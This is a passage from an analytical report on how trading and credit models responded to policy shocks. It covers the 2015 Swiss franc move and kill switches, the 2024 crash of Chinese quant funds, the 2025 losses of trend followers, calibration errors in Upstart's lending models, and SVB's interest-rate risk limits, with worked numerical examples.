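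The EBS data are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Orders from non-bank firms' computers fell sharply for several minutes after the announcement, then returned to their earlier share of volume. The records do not show why any order disappeared. A firm may have used an emergency stop, its algorithm may have reduced its orders as volatility rose, or a risk manager may have intervened.

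Breedon and colleagues conclude that markets need traders who respond to stress in different ways. A firm can also retreat partially, by offering smaller amounts at wider spreads. Its customers then pay more but can still trade. To do this, the firm must decide in advance how much it is willing to lose while its model is in doubt.

### Kill switches, price limits and trading halts

A kill switch immediately cancels a firm's open orders and usually blocks new ones. Since January 2018, EU Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately. EU law also requires trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading after a sharp price move. These rules took effect after the franc episode, and they generally do not cover currency trades for immediate delivery, such as those in the EBS data. In 2018, Britain's Prudential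 Regulation Authority proposed that firms identify the senior managers responsible for stress-testing algorithms before deployment.

In 2015 some firms stopped trading voluntarily. An outside trader told Detrixhe, Cudmore and Meakin, in *Bank Currency Platforms Suffer Franc Trading Tremors After SNB*, that Deutsche Bank's electronic platform temporarily stopped quoting prices. Forex.com, a platform for individual traders, suspended franc trading for about an hour. *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data*, a Bank of England study of currency derivatives, found that dealer banks supplied little liquidity in the first hour and that trading in franc options practically stopped.

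The currency broker FXCM had automatic circuit breakers, which halted its trading until 10:23. Euromoney's *Circuit breakers* says they activated within ten seconds of the announcement, but it also reproduces the company's own timeline, which gives 57 seconds. The later time fits the EBS data, in which prices had hardly moved before then. FXCM still needed a $300 million rescue loan. A halt prevents new trades, but existing positions keep losing value while it lasts.

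FXCM's chief executive, Drew Niv, argued that the market could have kept working if every platform had used circuit breakers. EBS had none. Niv's critics replied that currency trading has no central exchange, so nobody could enforce a general halt. Glenn Stevens, who ran the rival broker Gain Capital, added that banks have no duty to keep buying and selling in a crisis.

Events in the futures market support the critics' doubts about a partial halt. CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, had introduced price limits on currency futures on 22 December 2014, less than four weeks before the SNB's decision. When a price reaches a limit, trading pauses and then resumes with a wider limit. Franc futures hit their limits three times on 15 January while the franc kept rising elsewhere. Futures prices diverged wildly from prices elsewhere, according to *CME price limits caught out by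 Swiss franc surge*, and the rule may have added to the disruption.

CME staff then removed the limits altogether. CME Group's *Notice of Emergency Action* (2015) gave its control centre the authority, from 20 January, to widen or remove limits at any time and to decide whether a halt should go ahead. This improved escalation, because the staff watching the market, who had needed to improvise on 15 January, could now override a rule that did not fit the situation.

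EBS told Finance Magnates that the shock would have been much greater without a central place to trade. Its records show that trading continued all day, but that for a few seconds there was no buyer for the euro at any price.

### Chinese quantitative funds in early 2024

Quantitative funds choose their trades with computer models. By the end of 2023, many of those in China had invested heavily in small companies' shares, which tend to be mispriced more often. Some of their products aimed to beat a share index. Others were "market-neutral", buying shares and selling index futures so that a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out. Many market-neutral funds magnified their returns by borrowing from brokers through "direct market access" (DMA) products.

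Shares of small Chinese companies began to slump in January 2024. Bloomberg's *‘Markets are brutal’* (2024) uses fund managers' letters to clients to reconstruct what followed. As investors withdrew money, funds had to sell shares. The decline then triggered losses on "snowballs", contracts that pay regular interest unless an index falls below a set level, and the brokers who had issued them sold index futures. That made hedging more expensive for market-neutral funds, so they sold more shares, and small companies' share prices fell further.

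The Chinese government meanwhile tried to stop the wider decline. State-backed funds bought shares in large and medium-sized companies, and regulators restricted share lending to investors who wanted to bet on a fall. By 7 February, Regulation Asia had reported that the state investor Central Huijin had expanded its purchases of index funds. The support lifted the main indices, but investors moved into larger companies and small ones fell further behind.

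Falling small-company shares and a rising index were the worst combination for a leveraged market-neutral fund. Suppose a fund has 100 million yuan of its clients' money, holds 300 million of small companies' shares and has sold 300 million of index futures. If the shares fall by 2% while the index rises by 3%, the fund loses 6 million on the shares and 9 million on the futures, or 15% of its clients' money. Without borrowing, it would have lost 5%.

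Qatar Tribune's *Chinese hedge funds struggle to calm investors amid losses* reports that many quantitative products lost more than 15% in a single week. Large managers' products that tracked the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized companies, trailed it by an average of 12 percentage points in the two weeks to 8 February.

### Broken models or crowded trades

The manager Mingxi Capital blamed "a series of external interventions" that models could not predict or adapt to. On this account, the models were trained when the state bought less and investors could borrow shares more freely, and policy then changed how prices moved, which would be concept drift.

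Li Minghong, who invests in hedge funds at Beijing Yikun Asset Management, called the episode a liquidity crisis caused by "a stampede from crowded quant strategies". In his account, the models' forecasts might have been sound, but too many funds had bought the same shares with borrowed money and had to sell at the same time. The managers who blamed policy were writing to clients who might withdraw their money, so they had a reason to blame something outside their control.

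A fund's daily holdings, borrowing and forecasts would help show whether state intervention or crowding caused its losses. If intervention broke the models, their forecasts should have worsened even for shares that few other quantitative funds owned, starting when the state began buying or restricted share lending. If crowding caused the losses, they should have been largest in the shares that the funds had in common. Funds that owned those shares but had not borrowed should have been able to wait, and should have recovered most of their losses once the forced selling ended.

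The public evidence on timing is mixed. Bloomberg's *China widens stock trading curbs on quants, some offshore units* reports that an index of small companies was already in its seventh losing session when regulators widened their restrictions in early February, so the wider restrictions did not start the slump. But regulators had halted some share lending the week before, and *How China’s equities intervention caused a quant fund quake* attributes the collapse of the leveraged trade to state purchases.

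There is better evidence that crowding existed beforehand. In *Micro-Cap Crowding and Liquidity Crunch in China Quant Funds* (2024), MSCI, which compiles share indices, reports that its measure of crowding in the smallest companies reached a five-year peak near the end of 2023. Exposure to small companies explained about 30% of the losses at the worst-performing quantitative mutual funds. MSCI had to use holdings from the previous June, which the funds may have changed since, so the other 70% is not necessarily the effect of policy.

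Leverage was probably not the only cause, because index-tracking products usually borrow little and they also lagged badly. Forced sales by leveraged funds could still have pushed down shares that both kinds of fund held. The products also lagged because few shares beat the index during the rally. The CSI 500 rose by almost 13% in the week to 8 February, but only 11% of mainland shares rose by more than that. The manager High-Flyer, whose products often held more than 2,000 shares each, said that they would trail the index by a wide margin in such conditions. A random selection of that many shares would probably have done the same, so the products could have lagged without any failure of forecasting.

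Prices recovered quickly once state-backed funds began to support small companies as well. Later in February, an index of small companies was 18% above its 5 February close, which suggests that forced selling had pushed prices too low. Hedgeweek's *Chinese quants see heavy losses amid regulatory crackdown* reports that quantitative funds still lost an average of 8.6% over the first half of 2024, compared with 3% for Chinese share-trading hedge funds generally. However, that half-year includes February, so these figures give little indication of whether the models had recovered by the summer.

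In the most convincing account, crowding and leverage made the funds vulnerable, and the intervention then compounded their losses. Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at the hedge-fund firm Man Group, made this argument in a note described in Bloomberg's *Man Group Says China Stock Rout Mirrors 2007 US Quant Meltdown*. Fang calculated that the gap between the smallest and largest companies was a "10-sigma" move, or ten standard deviations from the average. A normal distribution would practically never produce a move that large, so the figure mainly shows how badly that distribution describes a market in which many funds must sell together.

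A drift monitor on a model's forecast errors could detect a broken relationship only after losses began. Crowding was measurable months earlier, but a fund would have had to check its competitors' holdings as well as its own model.

Lingjun Investment and Qilin Investment told clients that they had upgraded their models over the week-long Lunar New Year holiday, while Yanfu Investments made no manual changes and expected its returns to recover on their own, as they had after earlier downturns. Yanfu reported a significant rebound in some products on 8 February, but without comparable results from all three firms, it is unclear which approach was better.

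### Stopping funds from selling

To keep prices up, Chinese authorities barred some DMA products from reducing their positions, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Quant Funds to Phase Out Strategy Blamed for Turmoil* (2024). A kill switch lets a firm stop placing orders when it doubts its model, but this restriction prevented firms from reducing their risk. It also delayed some of the selling, since managers cut positions as soon as the authorities let them, Mingxi said.

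The best-documented halt was Lingjun's, which came after the worst losses. On 19 February, the first trading day after the holiday, Lingjun's programs sold 2.57 billion yuan ($360 million) of shares within a minute. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's 2024 decision on Lingjun covers the 1.195 billion yuan of shares sold in Shanghai, where the main index fell by about 0.6% during the sales. The exchange ruled that the program trading had seriously disrupted normal trading and suspended the accounts from 20 to 22 February. The Shenzhen exchange imposed the same three-day ban.

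Xue and Zhen reported for Reuters that Lingjun had apologised. The exchange's decision shows that computer programs placed the orders, but not why they sold so much at once or whether anyone at Lingjun tried to stop them. The suspension penalised Lingjun, but it began a day after the sales and so could not have limited their effect. An automatic cap on how much a fund may sell per minute would have acted in time.

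Regulators then turned to leverage in late February, telling some funds to phase out their DMA products for outside clients and limiting borrowing on products that invested the funds' own money. Shanghai Banxia, a hedge fund, estimated that DMA products had held up to 200 billion yuan at the start of the year. The news set off fears of more forced selling, and an index of very small companies fell 6.8% in a day. A measure meant to reduce crowding could therefore cause losses in crowded trades.

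### Trend followers in 2025

Trend-following funds buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, usually by statistical rules. These rules resemble drift monitors because they respond only once there is enough evidence that a price has changed direction. They do well when the change lasts and badly when it soon reverses.

Policy reversals in 2025 exposed this weakness. Suppose a fund owns shares when a tariff announcement sends the market down 10%. Following its trading rule, the fund then bets on further falls, just before the government suspends the tariffs and the market rises 10%. The fund loses 10% twice and ends down 19%, while an investor who held the shares throughout is down only 1%.

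Real trend-following funds spread their bets over many markets and change them gradually, but their losses were still large. Hedgeweek's *Trend following hedge funds suffer worst start to year since 1998* reports that they were down 9.6% by the end of June. Systematica's BlueTrend fund had lost 16.7% and Aspect Capital's main fund 14.5%, while funds whose managers traded on their own judgement of the economy were up 10.5%.

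Tariffs explain only part of trend followers' recent losses. Cambridge Associates' *Does Trend-Following's Recent Struggle Signal That the Strategy Is Structurally Broken?* reports that their main index fell 20.4% between May 2024 and May 2025, so the decline began almost a year before the April 2025 tariff announcement. The paper concludes that the strategy is not structurally broken. The index has fallen by more than 10% 16 times since 2000, and it usually recovered. An investor who treated every such fall as proof of a regime shift would have had many false alarms.

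The funds recovered in the second half of the year. *CTAs End 2025 on a Positive Note* (Lambert, 2026) reports that systematic traders finished 2025 up 1.66%, well behind the 8.72% gain of traders who used their own judgement. An index from the research firm HFR shows a 5.82% gain for systematic funds, helped by a falling dollar and rising metal prices.

Managers had also been changing their models. In the spring Man Group called 150 quantitative staff back to the office full-time for a confidential project to adapt its models and trade execution. Cambridge Associates says many managers have refined their models to follow shorter trends, use new kinds of data and adjust risk more quickly. New trends appeared in the same months, so the recovery does not show that these changes worked. Faster models would have sold sooner after the April announcement and bought back sooner after the suspension,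 but they would also have traded on many smaller moves that did not become trends.

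## Credit models as relief ended and interest rates rose

A trend-following fund learns within days whether it reacted too early or too late. Lenders must also decide when to react, but loans take months to go bad. Even then, a common test of credit models can miss the problem because it checks how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, not whether its default probabilities are well calibrated.

One of the fullest public records of this problem comes from Upstart, a US company that uses machine-learning models to approve loans and set their interest rates. Its models first underestimated risk as pandemic relief ended, then became more conservative in 2025 in response to signals that soon reversed. Policy, together with inflation, caused much of the first shock, but policy's role in the second is unclear.

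### Ranking without calibration

In the 1,000-loan example, both groups' default rates double but the riskier half is still riskier, so the ranking score barely changes. The score uses only the order of the predictions, so dividing every predicted probability by ten would not change it. The simplest check of calibration divides actual defaults by predicted ones, which gives 120/60, or 2, in the example.

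A lender with enough money for 500 loans only needs to rank applicants well by risk, because it can lend to the 500 safest. To set interest rates, it also needs accurate probabilities of default. If it makes one-year loans, loses the whole amount when a borrower defaults, and wants a 5% return, it must charge the lower-risk group about 7.1% and the higher-risk group about 16.7%.

| Group | Predicted default rate | Interest rate | Return if the prediction is right | Return if defaults double |
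|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 2% | 7.1% | 5% | 2.9% |
| Higher risk | 10% | 16.7% | 5% | −6.7% |

Both predictions are wrong by the same factor, but the error lowers returns by about two percentage points on the lower-risk loans and almost 12 on the higher-risk loans. The owners of the riskier loans will therefore notice the problem first, and at Upstart those owners were mostly outside investors.

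### Upstart's loans as relief ended

On Upstart's online loan marketplace, banks and credit unions usually keep the lower-risk loans, while institutional investors, such as private credit funds, buy most of the higher-risk ones. Fees made up about 95% of Upstart's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to its amended quarterly report, *Form 10-Q/A* (2026). The lenders and investors who hold the loans therefore bear most of the losses when a predicted probability is wrong.

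In 2020 the US government's stimulus pushed defaults far below their usual level, and defaults rose sharply after the stimulus ended in late 2021. Paul Gu, one of Upstart's founders, said on Upstart's podcast that every type of borrower was doing better than expected in mid-2021, and that almost every type was doing worse by mid-2022. Upstart's model was badly calibrated in both periods, but in the first it overestimated defaults, so investors had no reason to complain. A lender that watches only for losses would have missed that error, and might have taken the low defaults as proof that its model was good.

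On 8 August 2022 Upstart forecast that its revenue would fall by 25% from the second quarter to the third. Dave Girouard, then its chief executive, published a defence of the model the same day. *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022) reported how the loans made from 2018 to 2021 were expected to perform. Lenders group loans into vintages by the quarter in which they were made.

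| Loans made from 2018 to 2021 | Expected result, as of July 2022 |
|---|---|
| Kept by banks and credit unions | Every vintage at or above its target return |
| Bought by institutional investors | 12 vintages above target, five below |
| All loans, with equal amounts in each vintage | 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8% |

The first two rows differ as the pricing example predicts, since the investors held the riskier loans. The counts in the second row may be unreliable, because they add up to 17 and four years have only 16 quarters.

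These figures were also forecasts. Loans from the last quarter of 2021 were only seven to ten months old, so most of the evidence about the newest and most doubtful vintages was not yet available. Weighting every vintage equally can also hide a bad one. Suppose three quarters return 12% and a fourth returns 2%, but the fourth is five times as large as each of the others. The equally weighted average return is 9.5%, but the return on all the money invested is only 5.75%.

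### The August 2022 defence

Girouard mainly argued that the model still ranked borrowers well. Upstart sorted almost two million loans by the borrower's conventional credit score and by its own risk grade. Default rates rose steadily from the safest grade to the riskiest among borrowers with similar credit scores, but varied relatively little with credit score among borrowers with the same grade. By the company's measure, its model separated safe from risky borrowers five times as precisely as the credit score did, and Girouard was confident that the model had never been more accurate.

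This is good evidence that the grades contained information that the credit scores lacked. But the comparison pooled four years of loans, so it cannot show whether the ranking stayed accurate after the stimulus ended. Investors most needed to know how many borrowers would default, and they could not have learned that from even a perfect ranking.

Girouard addressed calibration separately. Overall default rates depend on the economy, and he thought it unrealistic to expect a risk model to predict major economic events or policy changes reliably. Upstart instead aimed to react faster than anyone else, adopt a consensus view of the future, and reach its target returns on average over a whole credit cycle. He wrote that by August the company had calibrated its model for two more years of economic slowdown.

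The argument would be reasonable if the end of the stimulus had been a surprise, but Girouard himself described the resulting rise in defaults as "expected". Its size was hard to predict, but a lender can still charge more or lend less before the rise arrives. Aiming for the right return over a full cycle also does little to help an investor who bought only during the bad part.

### Lenders and investors stop buying

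Some lenders and investors paused or reduced their loan purchases in 2022, which Girouard attributed to growing fear of losses. He thought those who continued could have made cautious loans at higher profits because there was less competition, but many still left. Rising interest rates also reduced demand from borrowers by making Upstart's offers more expensive.

The firms that pulled back used their authority to stop funding the model's decisions, without having to change the model or even prove it wrong. This was an effective form of escalation for each firm, but it left the marketplace short of money for good loans as well as bad ones.

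Upstart fell back on its own money while it looked for investors who would commit theirs for longer. By mid-2026 more than half of its funding came from such commitments and other arrangements in which it shared the investment. These arrangements make the business more stable, but they also make it harder for an investor to leave quickly when it doubts the model, so the terms of each agreement matter more. For example, a long commitment with a limit on expected losses would let the investor stop buying if the model's calibration failed.

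### Separating the economy from the borrower

In 2023 the company introduced the Upstart Macro Index to measure how much of a change in defaults comes from the economy. If it lent to exactly the same people in two different years, any difference in their default rates would have to come from conditions, not from the borrowers. Since no lender can do that, Upstart uses a fixed "reference model" to allow for differences between borrowers. The model estimates how often a group would default under constant conditions, and the index compares that estimate with what happened:

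index = actual default rate / default rate expected under baseline conditions

In the 1,000-loan example, the index would be 2. Upstart's actual index was about 1.5 on 30 June 2026, so the economy was adding roughly 50% to the risk of an unsecured personal loan.

A lender also has to assume a future level of the index when it sets an interest rate. In Gu's example, a lender assumes 2.0 and the index turns out to be 1.8. Conditions are poor by historical standards, but defaults are 10% lower than the lender expected. A lender that assumed 1.2 would have 50% more defaults than it expected in the same economy.

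This is better than a ranking score because it measures the right error and indicates roughly how large the correction should be. Gu argued that choosing different kinds of borrower could not replace it, because no set of characteristics makes someone immune to an economic shock.

A single index can still be wrong for individual groups. Suppose each group has 500 borrowers, and the lower-risk group's default rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the higher-risk group's rises only from 10% to 12%. There are 80 defaults instead of the predicted 60, so the index is 1.33. Multiplying every prediction by 1.33 gives the right total, but it predicts 13 defaults instead of 20 in the lower-risk group and 67 instead of 60 in the higher-risk group. Something similar happened at Upstart. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sanjay Datta, said the index was about 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers, those with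 low credit scores, and considerably higher for people with scores in the low to middle 700s.

Anything the reference model cannot explain also appears in the index as an effect of the economy. For instance, when Upstart's interest rates rise, applicants with better offers may go elsewhere. If those who remain are riskier than their applications suggest, defaults and the index will rise even in an unchanged economy. The lender may still set roughly the right interest rate, but it will misunderstand the cause and may expect the problem to disappear when the economy improves.

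Measuring current conditions also doesn't tell a lender how they will change over the life of a loan. Upstart's 2026 report gives expected results for personal loans made from the second quarter of 2023, the year the company introduced the index, to the first quarter of 2026. Upstart expects five of these 12 quarterly vintages to miss their targets, all among the first seven. It attributes the later improvement to more cautious lending, a steadier economy and better models.

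An equal investment in all 12 vintages should still earn about 10.8% a year, which Upstart describes as in line with its target. Upstart places five vintages below target and the other seven in line with it, so either the shortfalls are small or some of the "in line" vintages beat the target. The 12 vintages exclude all the loans Upstart made in 2021 and 2022, as relief ended and interest rates began to rise.

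### The model turns cautious in 2025

In the summer of 2025 the macro index rose by almost 0.2, and the model instead approved fewer people, charged higher rates and offered some borrowers smaller loans. The index then fell back. Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records executives explaining this to analysts on 4 November.

The conversion rate, the share of rate requests that end in a loan, fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third. Applications rose by more than 30% to over two million, the most in three years. Lending was about $2.9 billion, almost the same as in the previous quarter and below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected.

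The lower conversion rate is enough to explain most or all of that gap. Upstart arranged 428,056 loans in the quarter, averaging about $6,670 each (Upstart, 2025). At the previous conversion rate, the same number of requests would have produced about 69,000 more loans, worth roughly $460 million. This slightly overstates the model's effect, because Upstart had just begun including home loan requests in the calculation. Upstart estimates that this change would have lowered earlier conversion rates by less than half a percentage point.

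Executives differed somewhat on what else contributed. Girouard said no other factor was involved. Gu said marketing had also reached people less likely to qualify, and Datta mentioned competition for borrowers with high credit scores. None of them traced the economic signals to a particular policy. Datta thought recent tariffs had only a muted effect on inflation.

One of the signals was that borrowers were repaying their loans early more often, which usually means their finances are improving. But a loan that ends early earns less interest to offset other borrowers' defaults, so the model set higher rates for new borrowers. Anyone monitoring only interest rates could easily have mistaken the increase for a rise in predicted defaults.

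### Noise in a fast model

Gu blamed part of the reaction on sampling error. Upstart wants its models to detect changes quickly in small groups, such as federal employees or service-sector workers, and small groups produce noisy figures. Suppose a group has 5,000 loans, of which 1% default each month. Chance will typically move the monthly total of 50 by about seven, or 14%, in either direction. If the group's index is about 1.4, it would move by 0.2, as much as the whole rise Upstart saw that summer. Upstart's overall index draws on many more loans and should be much steadier.

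Upstart said that new methods would halve the unwanted monthly variation in how calibration affects conversion. Gu did not explain how they work. Halving sampling error usually requires four times as much data, for example by averaging four months instead of one, but a sudden change would then take four months to show up in full. A lender can avoid this trade-off between noise and delay by finding better information, such as an earlier sign of trouble than a missed payment. Pooling similar groups would also reduce the noise without adding delay, though it could hide a policy change that affects only one of them.

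### Whether overreacting is better

Girouard told analysts that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts, "because it did revert". Upstart's experience gives this view some support. In 2022, after its model had underestimated risk, funding became scarce and the company forecast a 25% fall in quarterly revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, when the model overreacted, fee revenue was about 6% lower than expected, but the company still made a $32 million profit. However, the 2022 shock was far larger, so the comparison does not show what each type of error would cost in the same conditions.

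A lender that wrongly rejects a good borrower loses its profit on that loan, while one that wrongly accepts a bad borrower can lose most of the money it lent. If a good loan earns $500 and a bad one loses $5,000, a lender does better to reject anyone with more than about a 9% chance of default. This difference justifies setting a cautious threshold, which a lender can do with a well-calibrated model, but it does not justify exaggerating the risk. A model that overreacts to every signal will also lead the lender to reject good borrowers repeatedly, and the harm to those borrowers does not appear in the lender's accounts.

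American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that John Hecht, an analyst at Jefferies, found Upstart's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. David Scharf of Citizens wrote that such "bumps or misreads" made it less certain that Upstart could deliver better returns than other lenders that use machine learning. On the call, Reginald Smith of JPMorgan said that two competitors, LendingClub and SoFi, had reported strong lending. Girouard replied that Upstart could not know how their models worked, and that a lender can always find a way to grow. Upstart's shares opened 14.8% lower the next day.

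Gu allowed that, with hindsight, one could call the model's caution in summer 2025 "a bit of a false negative", meaning that it had turned away people who would have repaid. Later evidence on whether this was a false alarm is mixed. Upstart expects loans made in 2025 to return roughly what it aimed for. If the model had greatly exaggerated the risk, the loans it approved should have done better than that, because it charged those borrowers higher rates. The index was also high again by mid-2026. In November 2026 Upstart lowered its forecast of annual revenue from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, and Gu, by then chief executive, cited economic pressure, according to FinancialContent's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). None of this proves that the earlier caution was right, since conditions may have worsened for new reasons.

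Rejected applicants would provide better evidence, but a lender has no repayment record for loans it never made. Excessive caution can therefore last much longer than excessive optimism, which eventually produces defaults. A lender could test for excessive caution by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its threshold. If it lends to 1,000 of them with a predicted default rate of 15% and only 100 default, the model overestimates that group's risk. This is the only direct way to find out, but it costs money and takes months.

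Upstart changed its definition of the conversion rate at the end of 2025, which lowered the figure for the second quarter of that year from 23.9% to 21.0%. In 2026 it announced that it would stop reporting the rate from 2027, because the measure no longer reflected the performance of a business with many more products. Outsiders will then no longer have the figure that made the 2025 episode visible.

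### Who can overrule the model

Girouard told analysts that "the model is always right" and that Upstart does not overrule it. This policy helps when a model turns cautious, because managers who have promised investors growth will be tempted to loosen standards. Upstart let its revenue fall short instead. People at Upstart still decided how quickly the model should respond. Gu said they had been "knowingly making a choice" to be somewhat more conservative, and they changed the calibration method after seeing the results.

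But a firm that never overrules its model gives up a useful fallback after a policy announcement. An overlay could raise predicted risks before any borrower misses a payment, and the lender could withdraw it if defaults stayed low. To limit the temptation that worries Girouard, a lender could allow overlays that tighten lending but require independent approval for any that loosen it. That rule would not have prevented the mistake that Upstart's critics saw in 2025, when they thought the model's predictions made lending too cautious.

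### The lawsuits

Investors sued after each episode, with nearly opposite allegations. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a May 2022 complaint alleged that Upstart had failed to disclose that its model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates. It also alleged that the company had hidden the effect on its conversion rate and the likelihood that it would have to fund loans itself. The plaintiff dropped that case in July 2022, but a related one went ahead in Ohio.

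Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023) reports that Judge Algenon Marbley dismissed some of the claims in the Ohio case in September 2023 but let investors proceed with others about allegedly misleading statements on the model. In March 2025 the court allowed the investors to sue as a class. That September it let them amend their complaint to bring back as a defendant Third Point, an early investor in Upstart that had sold its shares. Third Point has asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, and the court had not set a hearing, according to Upstart's report for the second quarter of 2026. Upstart considers the remaining claims without merit. Several related suits against Upstart's directors are on hold until the main case ends.

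The second case began on 7 April 2026 in California, when Anthony Dunn sued Upstart and four individuals, including Girouard, Datta and Gu (*Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*, 2026). It concerns Model 22, which Upstart launched in May 2025 and promoted as a way to approve more borrowers accurately. According to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on lawsuits against company directors, the suit alleges that the model frequently overreacted to negative economic signals, that Upstart overstated the model's accuracy, and that the model's caution made the company's revenue forecasts unreliable. Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes the case as at least the second securities suit over Upstart's risk algorithms.

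Upstart's report for the second quarter of 2026 does not list Dunn's case among the suits it describes as potentially significant. Neither case has established that the company misled anyone. The second case surprised the blog's author, who had expected a lender to get into trouble for approving too many risky borrowers rather than too few.

Both suits concern what Upstart told its shareholders, so even a ruling against it would not establish how good the models were. But they show a risk in advertising a model as fast and accurate without publishing its false alarm rate. If investors had known, for example, that the index could move by 0.2 and reverse within a few months, they would have had less reason to feel misled when that happened.

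### When policy changes the credit file

The borrowers that Upstart's models assessed changed their behaviour. US relief also changed the records that lenders use to judge borrowers. Under the CARES Act of March 2020, if a lender agreed to let a borrower postpone payments on an account that was up to date, the lender generally had to keep reporting the account to credit bureaus as up to date. For student loans held by the federal government, the law treated each suspended payment as if the borrower had made it.

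The relief was meant to stop a temporary crisis from damaging people's credit for years, and it helped many borrowers who would soon recover. But it also changed what a clean record meant, because some people with clean records were paying every bill and others would have missed payments under the old rules.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 borrowers before the relief, 100 have a recent missed payment on file and each has a 30% chance of default, while the other 900 each have a 3% chance. A model that has learned these rates correctly predicts 57 defaults. The relief then hides 80 of the 100 missed payments. In this example, it does not change anyone's real risk, which isolates the effect of the records.

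| | Missed payment on file | Clean file | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relief | 100 | 900 | 57 | 57 | 0.73 |
| During relief, old model | 20 | 980 | 35 | 57 | 0.55 |
| After relief, model retrained during relief | 100 | 900 | 77 | 57 | 0.73 |

During the relief, the model treats the 80 risky borrowers as safe and predicts far too few defaults. Unlike in the 1,000-loan example, its ranking also gets worse, with a score close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor could correct the total, but the lender still would not know which clean files belong to risky borrowers.

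Suppose the lender then retrains its model on data from the relief period. The model learns that people with clean files default 5.2% of the time, which is true while the files omit missed payments. When normal reporting returns, the risky borrowers move back to the group with missed payments on file. The model still predicts that 5.2% of people with clean files will default, which is now about a third too many. Its ranking score has returned to normal, so a lender that checks only ranking would miss the error.

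Monitoring the model's inputs can help detect these changes. When the share of files with a missed payment falls from 10% to 2%, the population stability index rises to about 0.14, a moderate shift by the usual convention. When reporting resumes and the share returns to 10%, comparing the new files with those from the relief period gives the same 0.14. Comparing them with files from before the relief gives zero, even though the model retrained on relief-period data is now wrong. The reference period therefore needs to match the data that the current model learned from.

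### Student loans return to credit files

Student loans are the clearest real case, because their missed payments stayed off credit files for years and then returned within a few months. Recorded delinquencies jumped in 2025 and credit scores fell, but many of these borrowers had stopped paying much earlier, so their lower scores reflected an old problem rather than a sudden collapse in their finances.

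Before the drop in scores, a lender's model might have approved people based on scores that did not reflect their missed student-loan payments. After the drop, it might treat everyone with a new missed payment as it would have in 2019. But some borrowers had not made a payment for more than three years and may have missed the restart because they were confused about what they owed. If these borrowers repay their other debts more reliably than people who missed payments in 2019 did, a model that relies on the old relationship between missed payments and default will overestimate their risk.

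A lender can check this without waiting for a full set of defaults. It can look at how customers with newly reported student-loan delinquencies have been repaying its own loans. Those repayment records were accurate throughout the pause, unless the lender itself granted relief. If most of these customers are still paying on time, the lender has reason to give the new delinquencies less weight than older ones. If they have already begun to fall behind, it should raise its estimate of their risk immediately.

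The dates of these changes were public, so a lender could also have prepared for them. For each model input, the lender could record which policy affects how others report it, when that policy ends, and which years of the training data the policy covers. A model trained mainly on files from 2020 to 2024 would then have needed a review before the student-loan delinquencies returned, regardless of its ranking score at the time.

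## Silicon Valley Bank: a warning met by changing the model

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023 even though one of its own models had shown for years that rising interest rates could seriously damage it. The model was a conventional interest-rate risk calculation with no machine learning, so the case is mainly about how a firm escalates and acts on a warning.

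Policy caused much of the shock. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December, while funding for start-ups fell. The Federal Reserve was also SVB's main supervisor. Its review of its own conduct and a separate review by its Inspector General record in unusual detail who saw each warning.

### Economic value of equity

SVB's customers could withdraw most of their deposits at any time, but the bank invested much of the money in bonds and mortgage securities that would not mature for years. These securities lose value when interest rates rise, because new ones pay more.

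Banks measure the effect on next year's profits with net interest income, the interest they receive minus the interest they pay. To look further ahead, they calculate the economic value of equity (EVE):

EVE = present value of assets − present value of liabilities

A bank recalculates EVE for, say, a one-point rise in rates and sets a limit on how far it may fall. The result depends on duration, which is roughly the percentage of its value that an asset loses when rates rise by one point. A bond's duration follows from its payment dates, but a bank has to assume the duration of its deposits. If customers leave their money in accounts that pay almost nothing, the bank keeps its cheap funding while rates rise elsewhere, and this offsets part of the loss on its bonds. A longer assumed duration gives a larger offset:

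fall in EVE ≈ (*D*ₐ × *A* − *D*ₗ × *L*) × rise in rates

where *A* and *L* are the values of assets and liabilities, and *D*ₐ and *D*ₗ are their durations.

Suppose a bank has $90 billion of deposits and $100 billion of assets with a duration of four years, so its EVE is $10 billion. Its limit allows EVE to fall by at most 15% if rates rise by one percentage point.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits | Fall in EVE | Result |
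|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $4.0bn | $0.9bn | $3.1bn (31%) | Breach |
| 2 years | $4.0bn | $1.8bn | $2.2bn (22%) | Breach |
| 3 years | $4.0bn | $2.7bn | $1.3bn (13%) | Within limit |

If the bank changes its assumption from two years to three, the breach disappears, even though its bonds and deposits have not changed. (The example ignores the effect of the new assumption on the deposits' starting value.) The assumption matters more when rates rise further. For a four-point rise, the same arithmetic gives a loss of $5.2 billion if the deposits last three years, but $12.4 billion, more than the bank's entire economic value, if they last only one.

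### The breaches and the new assumption

SVB exceeded its own long-term limits on and off from 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. From September 2020 to October 2022, it was over its economic value of equity (EVE) limits most of the time.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of that review, states that reports of the breaches reached the risk committee of SVB's board, but that investigators found no evidence that the full board knew. The board could have ordered management to reduce the risk, but its statement of acceptable risk covered only net interest income under a gradual *fall* in rates of one percentage point. SVB's policy also did not specify what managers had to report when a breach lasted a long time.

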